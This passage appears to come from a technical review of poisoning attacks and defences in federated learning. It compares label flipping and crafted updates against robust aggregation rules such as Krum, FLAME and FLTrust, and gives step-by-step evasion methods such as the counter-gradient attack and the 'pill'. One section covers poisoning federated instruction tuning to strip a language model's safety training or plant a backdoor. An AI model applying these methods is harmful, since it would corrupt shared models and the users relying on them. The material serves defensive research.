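| Krum | Failed | Failed | Succeeded |

Clipping and the geometric median slowed the data-only attack, but the malicious client still planted the backdoor gradually by taking part repeatedly, so neither rule stopped one kind of attack while the other succeeded. Krum stopped the data-only attack but not direct update poisoning in both tasks, and Multi-Krum did the same for images. Wang and colleagues attribute the data-only failures to the length of the update. On the tweets, it was apparently short enough for Multi-Krum, which keeps most of the updates, but too long for Krum, which keeps one.

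The crafted attack needed tuning to get past the defenses. On CIFAR-10, a maximum distance of 2 worked against clipping but failed against Krum, Multi-Krum and the geometric median. Wang and colleagues then started at a smaller distance, 0.5 or 1.5, and reduced it by 0.2% per round. The advantage of writing the update directly therefore depends on the attacker knowing or guessing how close it must be to the other updates.

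Wang and colleagues did not tune the data-only attack against Krum to the same degree, but they did vary the share of rare inputs in the malicious client's data. Too few rare inputs made the backdoor weak, while a client with only rare inputs moved further from the shared model. A data-only attacker therefore has some control over this distance through the mixture. They suggest that better-chosen data, for example through image augmentation, might hide the update. The failures under Krum are for one sensible data-only attack, and the best one may do better.

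Krum worked against that attack, but it also rejected updates from honest clients. In one test, Wang and colleagues divided the Southwest pictures between the attacker and ten honest clients. Krum never selected an update from any of the eleven. Multi-Krum selected honest clients with these pictures only when several took part in the same round. In another test, all 90 clients had similar data except for one honest client with 588 additional, correctly labeled pictures of WOW Airlines planes. Krum rejected updates from both the attacker and this client, and the final model was bad at recognising WOW planes.

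Krum also affects the gap because a crafted update that gets past it should meet less opposition than it would under averaging, though Wang and colleagues do not draw this conclusion. Correctly labeled Southwest planes would counteract the backdoor, and Krum discards the clients that hold them. In the rough model of the contest between malicious and honest clients, this lowers $b$, the fraction of the distance that honest clients close per round. Under averaging, the attack weakened as honest clients held a larger share of the rare inputs with true labels, though it stayed fairly strong when they held half.

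Wang and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason why distance is a poor test for backdoors. Suppose that changing each backdoor input by at most $\varepsilon$ is enough to make the current model give the attacker's label. Under certain conditions, the attacker can then build the backdoor into the model by changing a single layer $l$, and the size of the change satisfies

$$\|W_l-W_l'\| \le \varepsilon\,\frac{\sqrt{|D_{\text{edge}}|}}{\rho_l}$$

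Here $W_l$ and $W_l'$ are the layer's weights before and after the backdoor is added, $|D_{\text{edge}}|$ is the number of backdoor inputs, and $\rho_l$ is the smallest singular value of the matrix of the layer's activations on all the data. Image classifiers are easy to fool with tiny changes to an image, so $\varepsilon$ is small and a backdoored model may lie very close to the clean one. However, the theorem's main condition is that the activations of all the data points are linearly independent, which is impossible if the layer has fewer units than there are data points. The theorem makes it plausible that close backdoored models exist, but the experiments are better evidence that attackers can find them.

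### Label flipping and crafted updates with an untargeted goal

Fang and colleagues report the most complete numbers, but their attacker wanted to raise the model's error rate on all inputs, so the results are not direct evidence about backdoors. By default, 20 of 100 clients were malicious, all 100 took part in every round, and the clients' data differed moderately. The label-flipping clients reversed the order of the class labels and otherwise trained as instructed.

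The crafted attack tries to move the shared model against the direction in which honest training would take it. Let $s$ be a list of +1s and −1s recording whether honest training would raise or lower each weight. Against Krum, the attack works as follows:

1. One malicious client prepares the model $G-\lambda s$, where $G$ is the current shared model, so that every weight moves the wrong way by $\lambda$.
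2. The attacker starts with the largest $\lambda$ that could possibly work and halves it until Krum would select this model.
3. The other malicious clients submit models almost identical to it, which lowers its score.

Against the median and the trimmed mean, the malicious clients send values just outside the honest range, on the side opposite to the direction of the honest updates. An attacker with full knowledge sees all honest models, while one with partial knowledge sees only what its own 20 clients would have sent and estimates the rest. The table gives error rates for neural networks under no attack, label flipping and the partial-knowledge attack, in that order.

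| Dataset | Krum | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 11% / 10% / 75% | 6% / 7% / 14% | 6% / 16% / 28% |
| Clothing pictures | 16% / 16% / 90% | 10% / 12% / 26% | 9% / 12% / 21% |
| Images of tumour tissue | 29% / 43% / 73% | 17% / 37% / 69% | 17% / 17% / 57% |
| Breast cancer measurements | 3% / 14% / 17% | 2% / 5% / 14% | 3% / 4% / 17% |

The crafted attack did more damage than label flipping in all twelve comparisons. Under Krum, it made the digit and clothing classifiers nearly useless, while label flipping had no effect. The gap was smaller on the breast cancer data, where label flipping under Krum came within three points of the crafted attack. Krum selects a single client's model, and each client held only four or five of that dataset's 455 training examples, so the selected model was probably unreliable even without an attack.

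These figures do not show whether the rules changed the gap, because the table has no column for plain averaging. Another of Fang and colleagues' experiments does show this, with a stronger data-only attack. They spent ten days on one graphics processor generating 240 poisoned examples, chosen to do the most damage to a simple classifier trained on 6,000 digits, and spread them among the 20 malicious clients. The attacker knew all the clients' data when generating these examples, while the crafted attack in the table again used only partial knowledge.

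| Rule | No attack | Optimised false data | Crafted updates | Difference between the attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 10% | 15% | 54% | 39 points |
| Krum | 23% | 25% | 85% | 60 points |
| Trimmed mean | 12% | 13% | 27% | 14 points |
| Median | 13% | 14% | 19% | 5 points |

Krum widened the gap by half, while the trimmed mean and the median narrowed it a great deal. The 39-point gap under plain averaging is probably an underestimate, because Fang and colleagues reused their attack on the trimmed mean there. An attacker free to scale its updates can ruin an averaged model completely, giving an error of about 90% when there are ten digits to classify. The gap under averaging would then be about 75 points, and Krum would have narrowed it slightly. For untargeted attacks, whether Krum narrows or widens the gap therefore depends on which crafted attack one allows against averaging,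 but the trimmed mean and the median narrow it in either case.

Fang and colleagues' other results fit the bell-curve calculation. Most attacks raised the error rate more when the clients' data differed more, though the effect of the crafted attack on Krum fluctuated. Fang and colleagues suggest that more varied honest models leave more room for an attack. The crafted attacks became effective once roughly 10% to 15% of clients were malicious, a far larger share than the backdoor attacks needed. Trimming more values weakened the attack but slightly raised the error rate when there was no attack.

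Crafted attacks also worked better when the attacker knew the server's aggregation rule. An attack designed for Krum raised the error under the trimmed mean only from 12% to 15%, and one designed for the trimmed mean had no effect on Krum. Part of the gap between the two kinds of attacker in these tables therefore comes from knowledge of the server, which is less useful to an attacker who can only change training data.

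### Crafted updates without coordination

The crafted attacks so far rely on malicious clients working together. Mouri and colleagues argue that this is unrealistic, since an attacker with 20% of a million clients would need to keep 200,000 devices in contact. In their attack, XFED, each malicious client acts alone and does not know which rule the server uses. XFED is a useful intermediate case because each client has no more information than a lone data-only attacker who can inspect the shared model. The main difference is that an XFED client can also write its own update.

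The client first computes an honest update $\phi$ and then sends

$$\phi - \mu\,\frac{\phi}{\|\phi\|}$$

which pushes it backward along its own direction by a distance $\mu$. The difficulty is choosing $\mu$ without seeing other clients' updates. The client looks instead at how far the shared model moved in each earlier round. For every weight, it takes the median of these movements and adds four times their median absolute deviation, a measure of spread that a few extreme rounds hardly affect. The length of the resulting list of numbers is $\mu$. The reasoning is that the movements the server has accepted before are a fair guide to what it will accept next.

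Mouri and colleagues tested this untargeted attack with 20% of clients malicious. The table gives the accuracy lost, in percentage points, alongside their results for Baruch and colleagues' attack.

| Rule | Digits, XFED | Digits, *A Little Is Enough* | CIFAR-10, XFED | CIFAR-10, *A Little Is Enough* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 81.4 | 5.0 | 76.5 | 38.9 |
| Multi-Krum | 12.5 | 7.7 | 21.9 | 22.4 |
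| Median | 12.2 | 8.0 | 26.1 | 18.8 |
| Trimmed mean | 15.2 | 6.9 | 51.2 | 38.6 |

All three robust rules greatly reduced XFED's damage on the digits, and all but the trimmed mean did so on CIFAR-10. But on the digits, the small coordinated shifts did more damage under every robust rule than under plain averaging, as the bell-curve calculation predicts for the median. This did not happen on CIFAR-10, so the prediction is not reliable for larger models.

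Mouri and colleagues left label flipping out of this comparison, citing earlier work that found data poisoning barely lowers accuracy, so their figures show the effect of the stronger attack but not the size of the gap. They also found that the accuracy lost to their attack fell as clients' data became more different. This seems to contradict Fang and colleagues, mostly because the two papers used different measures. Fang and colleagues reported the error rate under attack, while Mouri and colleagues reported the accuracy lost compared with an unattacked model, whose own accuracy also fell as clients' data became more different.

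The last table compares the rules with plain averaging. The untargeted entries give the error that each attack added in Fang and colleagues' test with optimised false data. Under averaging, the attacks added 5 and 44 points. None of these experiments compares the two attacks on a backdoor under the median or the trimmed mean.

| Rule | Effect on the data-only attack | Effect on update poisoning | Direction of the gap | Goal tested |
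|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | Blocked it on images and tweets | Succeeded without scaling | Wider | Backdoor |
| Krum | Added 2 points of error | Added 62 points | Wider, unless the attacker scales fully under averaging | Untargeted |
| Multi-Krum | Blocked it on images, not on tweets | Succeeded after tuning | Wider on images, unclear on tweets | Backdoor |
| Geometric median | Slowed it | Succeeded after tuning | Probably narrower, since extreme scaling gains little | Backdoor |
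| Median | Added 1 point of error | Added 6 points | Narrower | Untargeted |
| Trimmed mean | Added 1 point of error | Added 15 points | Narrower | Untargeted |

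## Do defences built against one attack stop the other?

Krum and the median use only an update's distance from the others to assess it. Some other defences look for signs of one attack, such as clients that resemble one another too closely or an update that is far too long. Mislabeled data and crafted updates leave different signs, so a defence built around one attack can miss the other. Two large benchmarks from 2025 tested defences against both attacks and reached conflicting results on some of the best-known defences.

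### Clients that resemble one another

FoolsGold is a defence against an attacker who runs many fake clients and gives them all the same falsified data. Their updates push the shared model in the same direction, while honest clients with different data push it in different directions. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, the server adds up each client's updates over all rounds so far and compares the totals by cosine similarity, using only the most influential weights of the output layer. Cosine similarity is 1 for two updates with the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. Clients that closely resemble others count for less in the average.

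To see how this works, suppose every client's update has a private part of length 1 that reflects its own data and is perpendicular to everyone else's. Malicious clients also share a backdoor part of length $\beta$. The cosine similarity of two malicious updates is then

$$\frac{\beta^2}{1+\beta^2}$$

This is 0.2 if $\beta = 0.5$ and 0.8 if $\beta = 2$, compared with 0 for two honest updates. The clients therefore stand out more when the false labels pull more strongly on the model.

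FoolsGold needs honest clients to hold different data. If their data is similar, their updates also have much in common, because they all reflect ordinary progress on the main task, and the server reduces the weight of these clients as well.

An attacker who writes the updates directly can keep them from looking alike. Suppose two malicious clients send $b + r$ and $b - r$, where $b$ is the backdoor part and $r$ is a random vector perpendicular to it and twice as long. The cosine similarity of the two updates is −0.6, but $r$ cancels when the server adds them, leaving the full $2b$. Clients that only falsify data have no comparable method, although they can train on different pieces of a trigger. If there is only one malicious client, there is no second malicious update for its own to resemble.

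### Traces in the output layer

LFighter, a defence against class-to-class label flipping, relies on the unusually large changes that false labels cause in two rows of the output layer. The server treats the two classes whose output weights change most as the likely source and target, and splits the clients into two groups by their gradients for those classes. It then discards the group that looks malicious, based on the size of each group and how tightly packed it is.

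*Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening for Robust Semi-Decentralized Federated Learning under Label-Flipping Attacks* (2026) describes a related defence called FLGT, in which the server derives a trust signal from the similarity of clients' last-layer updates and uses it to find and rescale suspicious updates.

Differences between clients' data can hide this trace. For example, an honest client might have 400 birds and no cars. Each bird raises the weights for bird and lowers those for car, as a green car mislabeled as a bird does. If the shared model gives the birds an average probability of 0.9 of being birds, their average coefficient in the bird row is −0.1, and together they contribute 40 in magnitude. A malicious client with 27 green cars labeled as birds contributes about 27, since each has a coefficient close to −1. With these invented numbers, the honest client looks more suspicious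 than the malicious one.

Stamped triggers should also be harder to find this way, because an attacker who stamps images of every class and labels them all as birds creates a target class but no single source class. An attacker who writes the update directly can leave the output layer almost untouched and put the backdoor in an earlier layer.

### Clustering, clipping and noise

FLAME is a defence against backdoors, including those that malicious clients plant with scaled updates. It has three steps:

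1. The server measures the angle between every pair of updates, groups updates that point in similar directions, and discards those outside the main group.
2. It finds the median length of the round's updates and shortens any longer update to that length.
3. It averages the remaining updates and adds Gaussian noise to weaken whatever backdoor is left.

The noise has standard deviation $\sigma = \lambda S$, where $S$ is the median length and

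$$\lambda = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{2\ln\frac{1.25}{\delta}}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are the parameters of differential privacy, and smaller values mean more noise. The first two steps are meant to keep the necessary noise small, since noise also harms the main task.

Each step affects the two attackers differently. Scaling does not change an update's direction, so multiplying an update by 100 does not affect whether it passes the angle test. Clipping then removes the benefit of scaling. If seven updates have lengths 0.8, 0.9, 1, 1.1, 1.2, 1.5 and 100, the server shortens the last three to 1.1, the median, so a mislabeled client's update of length 1.5 and a crafted one of length 100 end up equally long. This threshold also falls as honest updates get shorter, unlike a fixed norm bound.

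Once updates are clipped, the angle test is the main obstacle to both attacks. It catches a label-flipping client only if the false labels make its update point in a very different direction from the honest ones, and the client can reduce that difference by also training on many correctly labeled examples. A client that poisons its update directly can choose the angle.

### A reference update from trusted data

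The designers of FLTrust gave the server a small clean dataset of its own. In each round the server trains on it, which yields a reference update $g_0$, and scores every client by the cosine similarity between its update $g_i$ and the reference. Negative scores become zero. The server then rescales all updates to the length of the reference and averages them by score:

$$\frac{1}{\sum_{j} S_j}\sum_{i} S_i\,\frac{\|g_0\|}{\|g_i\|}\,g_i \qquad\text{with}\qquad S_i = \max(0,\ \cos(g_i, g_0))$$

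FLTrust is a defence against crafted updates. Multiplying an update by 100 has no effect, because the server divides each update by its length, and reversing an update gives it a score of zero. The server computes the scores from its own data, so the method does not depend on honest clients being in the majority.

The formula protects less well against a backdoor. Suppose nine honest clients score 0.5 each, and the trusted data contain nothing like the backdoor inputs, so the backdoor part of the malicious update is perpendicular to the reference. If that part is half as long as the rest of the update, the malicious client's score falls only to $0.5/\sqrt{1.25} \approx 0.45$. It then receives 9% of the total weight, compared with 10% if all clients were weighted equally.

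Rescaling also helps a label-flipping client that trains as instructed. Its update shrinks as the model learns the false label, but FLTrust scales it back up to the length of the server's own update. FLTrust also scales down the large updates sent by direct poisoners, so both attackers' updates end up the same size.

The need for trusted data is a serious restriction. Dao and colleagues gave the server no clean data in their benchmark because they think assuming it has some contradicts the privacy guarantee of federated learning. An operator could collect its own examples instead of taking them from clients, but these would have to resemble the clients' data, which may be difficult for typed messages or rare diseases.

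### Seventeen defences in one benchmark

Zhang and colleagues built their benchmark, FLPoison, because researchers usually test a defence only against the kind of attack it was meant for. They tested 15 attacks against 17 defences on two image datasets, handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. All clients took part in every round, making either one or five passes over their local data. The data were either divided evenly or split with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of giving each client a random mix of classes, with its parameter set to 0.5 for a moderately uneven split. Testing every combination gave 2,040 settings.

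The table gives results for three of the attacks, averaged over the defences. Without an attack, average accuracy was 95.1% on the digits and 71.2% on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Success, digits | Success, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, digits | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping, one class to another | 26.6% | 9.1% | 91.5% | 70.1% |
| Stamped trigger with false labels (BadNets) | 73.3% | 74.2% | 94.2% | 69.7% |
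| Model replacement | 58.4% | 57.3% | 69.9% | 63.4% |

Label flipping did badly, as expected, because honest clients' labels contradict it. Surprisingly, a stamped trigger, which needs only false data, beat the crafted attack, model replacement, on both datasets and harmed ordinary accuracy less. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to tuning. Model replacement has several settings that suit one dataset and fail on another, while the stamped trigger has almost none. Since the attacker could also have sent the unscaled update, the result shows only that model replacement is fragile.

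The next table compares defences. The accuracy columns show averages over the untargeted attacks, all of which use crafted updates. The success columns show averages over the mixed group of targeted attacks.

| Defence | Accuracy under untargeted attacks, digits | Same, CIFAR-10 | Success of targeted attacks, digits | Same, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 62.4% | 57.2% | 76.7% | 57.9% |
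| Krum | 58.4% | 60.2% | 29.1% | 9.0% |
| Median | 72.5% | 68.8% | 42.4% | 54.5% |
| FoolsGold | 70.3% | did not run | 47.9% | did not run |
| FLAME | 76.6% | 67.4% | 22.2% | 17.9% |
| FLTrust | 92.0% | 72.0% | 18.8% | 46.3% |

FLTrust was the best defence against the attacks it was designed for, on both datasets. On the digits it also did best against targeted attacks, but on CIFAR-10 those attacks succeeded against it almost half the time. FLAME worked fairly well against the kind of attack it was not designed for. Krum was designed to stop crafted updates, yet on the digits it did worse against them than plain averaging, and it was among the best defences against backdoors. Zhang and colleagues found the same for Multi-Krum and two other rules from the literature on crafted updates. An untargeted attacker can craft updates to get past Krum, whereas most of the targeted attacks in the benchmark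 were not designed to do so.

Zhang and colleagues tested defences on the digits with 50 clients, raising the malicious share from 10% to 48%. As the share rose, untargeted attacks reduced accuracy by about 1% under FLTrust, about 20% under FLAME and about 35% under Krum. Against targeted attacks, FLTrust was one of the two defences whose results worsened most, while FLAME kept the attack success rate lowest.

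Uneven data hurt most of the defences that look for outliers. With five local passes on the digits, the average success rate of targeted attacks rose from 6.3% on evenly divided data to 40.3% on uneven data under FLAME, and from 20.0% to 45.8% under Krum. In the same test, it fell from 21.0% to 13.8% under FLTrust and from 76.0% to 35.5% under FoolsGold, whose design predicts a fall. But accuracy under FoolsGold was only 24.8% on the uneven data, which is too low for the model to be useful even if it resists the attack.

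### One trigger, trained in or scaled up

FLPoison's averages combine the two attackers, but BackFed compares 300 rounds of mislabeled data with a single round of scaled updates. Norm bounding reversed which attack was more effective in that comparison, and the table shows the results under other rules.

| Rule | CIFAR-10, mislabeled data | CIFAR-10, scaled update | Handwritten characters, mislabeled data | Handwritten characters, scaled update |
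|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 58.2% | 99.4% | 65.2% | 87.6% |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6% | 0.8% | 85.6% | 0.5% |
| Geometric median | 81.0% | 23.3% | 99.4% | 0.5% |
| Median | 59.5% | 49.8% | 26.4% | 0.7% |
| Krum | 5.1% | 75.8% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| FoolsGold | 86.5% | 100% | 98.3% | 100% |

On CIFAR-10, the trimmed mean stopped the scaled updates but not the mislabeled data, while Krum stopped the mislabeled data but not the scaled updates. Dao and colleagues attribute the trimmed mean's failure to the small share of poisoned examples, which makes a mislabeled client's update differ only subtly from the rest. They say Krum failed because the scaled updates, though far from the honest ones, were close to one another and so scored well.

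Several rules appear to help the data-only attack, raising its success from 58.2% to over 80%. Step size may explain some of this increase. Dao and colleagues set the server's learning rate to 0.1 for defences that use one, and found that larger steps make a backdoor succeed sooner and fade faster. Consistent with this, after the attack stopped, the backdoor stayed above 50% for 263 rounds under plain averaging and only 20 under the trimmed mean.

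FoolsGold failed against both attacks. With ten of 100 clients malicious and ten selected per round, about three rounds in four include at most one malicious client, so the server often has no pair of similar malicious updates to detect. The malicious clients also held different data, unlike the identical fake clients that FoolsGold is meant to catch. Even without an attack, a model trained under FoolsGold reached only 10.2% accuracy, compared with 74.8% under plain averaging.

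The two benchmarks' results differ most for FLAME. Zhang and colleagues found it to be among the best defences against targeted attacks. In BackFed, the stamped trigger succeeded 84.2% of the time on CIFAR-10 under FLAME, more often than under plain averaging. Only 4.1% of the updates FLAME discarded came from malicious clients, and it caught only 11.5% of the malicious updates. In rounds with no malicious client, it still discarded 39.3% of the updates. Discarding honest updates gives the remaining malicious ones a larger share of the average.

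Differences in set-up probably explain much of this. In FLPoison every client, including all the malicious ones, took part in every round. In BackFed the attack began after the model had converged, when honest updates point in largely unrelated directions, and a round usually had one malicious client or none. Grouping updates by angle then gives little basis for separating malicious updates from honest ones. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation by changing one condition at a time. The BackFed conditions are closer to training on phones, and the FLPoison conditions are closer to training among a small group of institutions.

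*Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (August 2026) reported a much smaller test, in which four clients trained a model that predicts engine failures. A backdoor succeeded 94.9% of the time under plain averaging, 49.8% under the trimmed mean or the median (which are the same rule with only four updates), and 6.4% under Krum. Krum also gave identical prediction errors under label flipping and under two attacks that reversed and enlarged the update, probably because the server never chose the malicious update. However, those errors varied widely from run to run, and Krum's guarantee requires at least five clients to cover even one malicious one.

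### When the label is a piece of text

In federated instruction tuning, clients train a shared language model on pairs of instructions and responses so that it learns to carry out requests. The response is the label. A malicious client can falsify it by writing an answer that praises a certain product or complies with a dangerous request, and then follow the training procedure correctly. Training still minimises the cross-entropy loss, but for each successive token of the response (usually a word or part of one), and the classes are the tens of thousands of tokens in the vocabulary.

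Much of what label-flipping defences depend on is missing when clients train a language model to write responses. There is no source or target class, and a false response consists largely of words that honest responses also use, so no two rows of the output layer stand out. Many systems also train only small added matrices, called adapters, and keep the original weights fixed, so the server receives no output-layer update to inspect. Honest clients may also differ a great deal, since one may hold programming questions and another medical ones.

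In an early demonstration in 2024, Ye and colleagues had malicious clients simply train on harmful responses. This undid much of the model's safety training, and the existing defences they tried hardly helped. Repairing the model afterwards with further training on safe examples worked better, but like FLTrust, it requires the server to have suitable data. The attack made the model less safe in general and planted no backdoor. A backdoor that changes the response only after a certain phrase would alter less of the model's behaviour and should be no easier to notice, though that is an inference from the image results.

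BackFed's text experiments used smaller models and tested only crafted updates. Dao and colleagues used model replacement against a next-word predictor trained on Reddit and a tweet classifier, again with 10% of clients malicious and all of those clients' examples poisoned. The attack's success rate stayed above 95% during the 200 rounds of attack and for 200 rounds afterwards, with little lasting harm to the main task. The experiments didn't include a data-only attack on the same models, so the size of the gap between the two kinds of attack on text is unknown.

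### Reshaping an update to pass

An attacker can combine the two methods, using false data to determine what the model learns and altering the update to hide the attack. *Poisoning with A Pill* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents a general method for hiding the attack. Its results concern untargeted attacks, which aim to raise the model's error rate.

Most crafted attacks change every weight, which gives the server a lot to detect. Guo and colleagues confine the attack to a tiny part of the network, which they call a pill:

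1. The attacker picks a random starting unit in the first layer and follows the largest connections through the network, keeping one unit per layer until the last two layers, where it keeps one per class.
2. It runs an existing attack but applies the result only to the weights in this narrow path.
3. It estimates an honest update by averaging what its own clients would honestly have sent, and inserts the poisoned path into it.
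4. It gradually reduces the connections between the path and the rest of the network toward zero, so that honest training interferes less.
5. It adjusts the sizes of the poisoned and honest parts to bring the whole update close to honest ones in both distance and angle.

The table gives error rates from one of the tests, in which clients held similar data. In the reversed-update attack, each malicious client computes an honest update, then sends it with its direction reversed.

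| Attack | Plain averaging | FLTrust | Multi-Krum | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.9% | 10.7% | 10.5% | 12.3% |
| Reversed updates | 94.3% | 11.4% | 10.8% | 13.6% |
| Reversed updates with the pill | 66.7% | 11.5% | 76.4% | 52.3% |
| Attack designed for the trimmed mean | 24.3% | 10.9% | 13.9% | 17.4% |
| The same attack with the pill | 61.8% | 57.6% | 63.8% | 45.3% |

Confining the reversed updates to a small path weakened them under plain averaging but made them highly effective against Multi-Krum. FLTrust resisted the reversed updates in both forms but failed against the other attack once the pill was added. One reason for this failure may be that Guo and colleagues let malicious clients train for longer before preparing the update, because they found that this brings its direction closer to the server's reference.

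The method rearranges another attack's output, so an attacker could presumably apply it to an update trained on flipped labels. The flipped labels would determine the attack's goal, but the attacker would also have to alter the update directly, which a client that trains as instructed could not do.

### Attacks that take too long

In a later version of their paper, Dao and colleagues conclude that most backdoor attacks need so much extra training and computation that a server could hinder them by setting a deadline for returning updates. This applies to both kinds of attack. One of their slow examples is IBA, which they class as data poisoning. In IBA, each malicious client trains a second network to design triggers, and continues until the triggers succeed often enough on its own data.

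Some crafted attacks are slower still. Zhang and colleagues found that Fang and colleagues' attack on Krum took 97 times as long as normal training, mainly because the attacker keeps recalculating its update until Krum would accept it. Shifting every weight slightly, as in *A Little Is Enough*, took far less time, and multiplying an update by 100 adds almost no time.

A deadline would therefore stop some of the best-disguised attacks of both kinds but leave the simple ones, which other defences handle better. Its effect also depends on where the attacker does the work. An attacker who writes the update directly can compute it on a rented server and use the phone only to send it. One who only falsifies data has to train on the phone at the prescribed pace, though stamping and relabelling the images beforehand is quick.

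Dao and colleagues give another reason to distrust some published results for elaborate attacks. They reviewed the original code and found that most attacks add the trigger to an image after the program has rescaled its pixel values, which nobody could do to a real input. The code for A3FL allowed pixel values outside the possible range, and the attack became much weaker once they corrected this. They also report that Neurotoxin's experiments used the same data to plant the backdoor and to test it, so the long-lasting backdoors reported for that method may be partly due to this overlap.

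## Can mislabeled data achieve whatever a crafted update can?

Experiments test only particular attacks, so when false data do little damage in one, a different dataset might have done more. Several groups have therefore tried to prove what false data can achieve, and their results look contradictory. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, prove that for some simple models a suitable dataset can steer training wherever a crafted update can. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, prove that changing only the labels is so weak an attack that plain averaging can be the best defence, although it is the rule that crafted updates defeat most easily. Both proofs can be correct because the first lets the attacker falsify whole examples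 and the second only their labels.

### The equivalence theorem

Farhadkhani and colleagues study personalised federated learning, in which each client keeps a model of its own and also helps to train the shared one. Training minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_i(\theta_i, D_i)+\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|G-\theta_i\|^2$$

Here $\theta_i$ is client $i$'s own model, $D_i$ is its data, $\ell_i$ is the loss of that model on those data, and $G$ is the shared model. The second sum, called the regulariser, penalises clients' models for differing from the shared one. Increasing $\lambda$ forces the models closer together, and the method approaches ordinary federated learning.

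In each round, client $i$ adjusts its own model $\theta_i$ and sends the server the vector $g_i = 2\lambda(G-\theta_i)$, where $G$ is the shared model. The server subtracts the sum of these vectors, times a learning rate $\eta$, from $G$. Farhadkhani and colleagues name three attacks that a malicious client $k$ can make. In data poisoning, the client falsifies its data and does everything else as instructed. In a model attack, it makes up $\theta_k$ and computes $g_k$ correctly from that. In a gradient attack, which is update poisoning in this setting, it sends any vector it likes as $g_k$.

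The proof requires two conditions. First, the loss must be convex, or bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys where training could get stuck. Second, if a client supplies enough data, all labeled by the same model, the client's own trained model must get arbitrarily close to that model, whatever data the other clients supply. Farhadkhani and colleagues call this second condition local PAC* learning, after the "probably approximately correct" framework of learning theory, and prove that linear and logistic regression satisfy it.

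Let $X$ be the shared model that the attacker wants, and let $G^*(D_k)$ be the shared model that training produces when the malicious client $k$ trains on the dataset $D_k$. Under these conditions, with a constant learning rate, some converging gradient attack leads the shared model to $X$ if and only if, for every $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a dataset $D_k$ with

$$\|G^*(D_k)-X\|\le\varepsilon$$

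A gradient attack converges if the vectors that the attacker sends settle down to a fixed one.

The theorem is consistent with the earlier example of a gradient that no data can produce. The theorem concerns only the final model, so the dataset need not reproduce the crafted vector in any particular round. The target $X$ can be any model, so the theorem covers backdoors in linear models.

### From a crafted update to a set of labels

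An invented example with a single weight illustrates the steps of the proof. Ten honest clients have so much data that their own models stay at 0. The attacker wants the shared weight to be 5. With $\lambda = 0.5$, each client sends $G-\theta_i$, and the shared model settles at the average of the eleven clients' models.

The attacker begins with what Farhadkhani and colleagues call the counter-gradient attack. It works out what the other clients sent in the previous round from the way the shared model moved, assumes that they will send the same again, and sends whatever vector would then land the shared model on $X$:

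$$g_k^t=\frac{G^t-X}{\eta}-\left(\frac{G^{t-1}-G^t}{\eta}-g_k^{t-1}\right)$$

The attacker needs to know only the learning rate, the last two shared models and its own target. Bhagoji and colleagues earlier used a similar estimate of the honest updates. With $\eta = 0.03$ and a start at 0, the shared weight goes to 5, then 3.5, 5.45, 4.4, 5.3 and 4.7. It overshoots because the attacker's estimate is always one round old, but it closes in on 5. Farhadkhani and colleagues prove that the attack always reaches its target under the squared penalty if the loss is convex and smooth and the learning rate is small enough.

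Once the shared weight has settled at 5, the ten honest clients together send 50 in each round and the attacker sends −50. The attacker can now replace this vector by a model. Client $k$ sends −50 honestly if its own model is

$$\theta_k = X-\frac{g_k}{2\lambda} = 5+50 = 55$$

and the average of ten zeros and 55 is indeed 5. This is model replacement again, since the attacker has multiplied its target by the number of clients.

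The last step is to find data that make the client's own model learn the weight 55. Suppose that each example has the input 1 and the label 55, and that the local loss adds up half the squared error of every example. The penalty pulls the client's model back toward the shared one, and more examples overcome it:

| Examples labeled 55 | Malicious client's own model | Shared model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.8 | 2.62 |
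| 10 | 50.4 | 4.58 |
| 100 | 54.5 | 4.95 |
| 1,000 | 54.9 | 5.00 |

The client can follow the training program exactly and still steer the shared model arbitrarily close to its target. To do so, it must be able to write a label of 55 when honest labels are near 0, and to add examples until their total weight outgrows the penalty. Adding examples works because the local loss is a sum over examples. If it were an average, a thousand copies of an example would count no more than one.

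### One data point, or two thousand

In linear regression the attacker can hit its target exactly with a single example. Let $g$ now stand for the sum of what the honest clients would send if the shared model were already at $X$. The attacker submits the input $g$ with the label $g\cdot\theta_k+1$, where $\theta_k$ is the model it needs to have, and the prediction error of 1 on this input pulls the client's model exactly hard enough to hold it at $\theta_k$. (Farhadkhani and colleagues print −1 in place of +1, which appears to be a slip, since it reverses the pull.) In the one-weight example:

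| Honest clients | Model the attacker needs | Input | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55 | 50 | 2,751 |
| 100 | 505 | 500 | 252,501 |
| 1,000 | 5,005 | 5,000 | 25,025,001 |

The input grows in proportion to the number of clients, and the label grows with the square of that number. Anyone who inspected such an example would see that it was abnormal, but no one inspects clients' data in federated learning. The attacker can also spread the effect over many inputs of ordinary size, but the number of inputs then grows with the square of the number of clients.

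Classification is harder for the attacker because a label must be one of a few classes, not an arbitrarily large number. In a two-class logistic model, weights of 20 and 55 both give an input of 1 a probability of practically 100% for the same class, so labels sampled from the two models would be identical. Inputs near the boundary between the classes are more informative. For an input of 0.01, a weight of 20 gives a probability of 55% and a weight of 55 gives 63%, so a moderate number of labels is enough to distinguish the two models.

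Farhadkhani and colleagues used this idea on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. One attacker joined ten honest clients with 6,000 images each and tried to make the shared model label every 0 as 1, every 1 as 2, and so on, with 9 labeled as 0. The attacker moved random images to the region where its own model $\theta_k$ gives all ten digits nearly the same probability, then labeled them with that model. With 2,000 such images against 60,000 honest ones, the shared model relabeled the digits as the attacker wanted.

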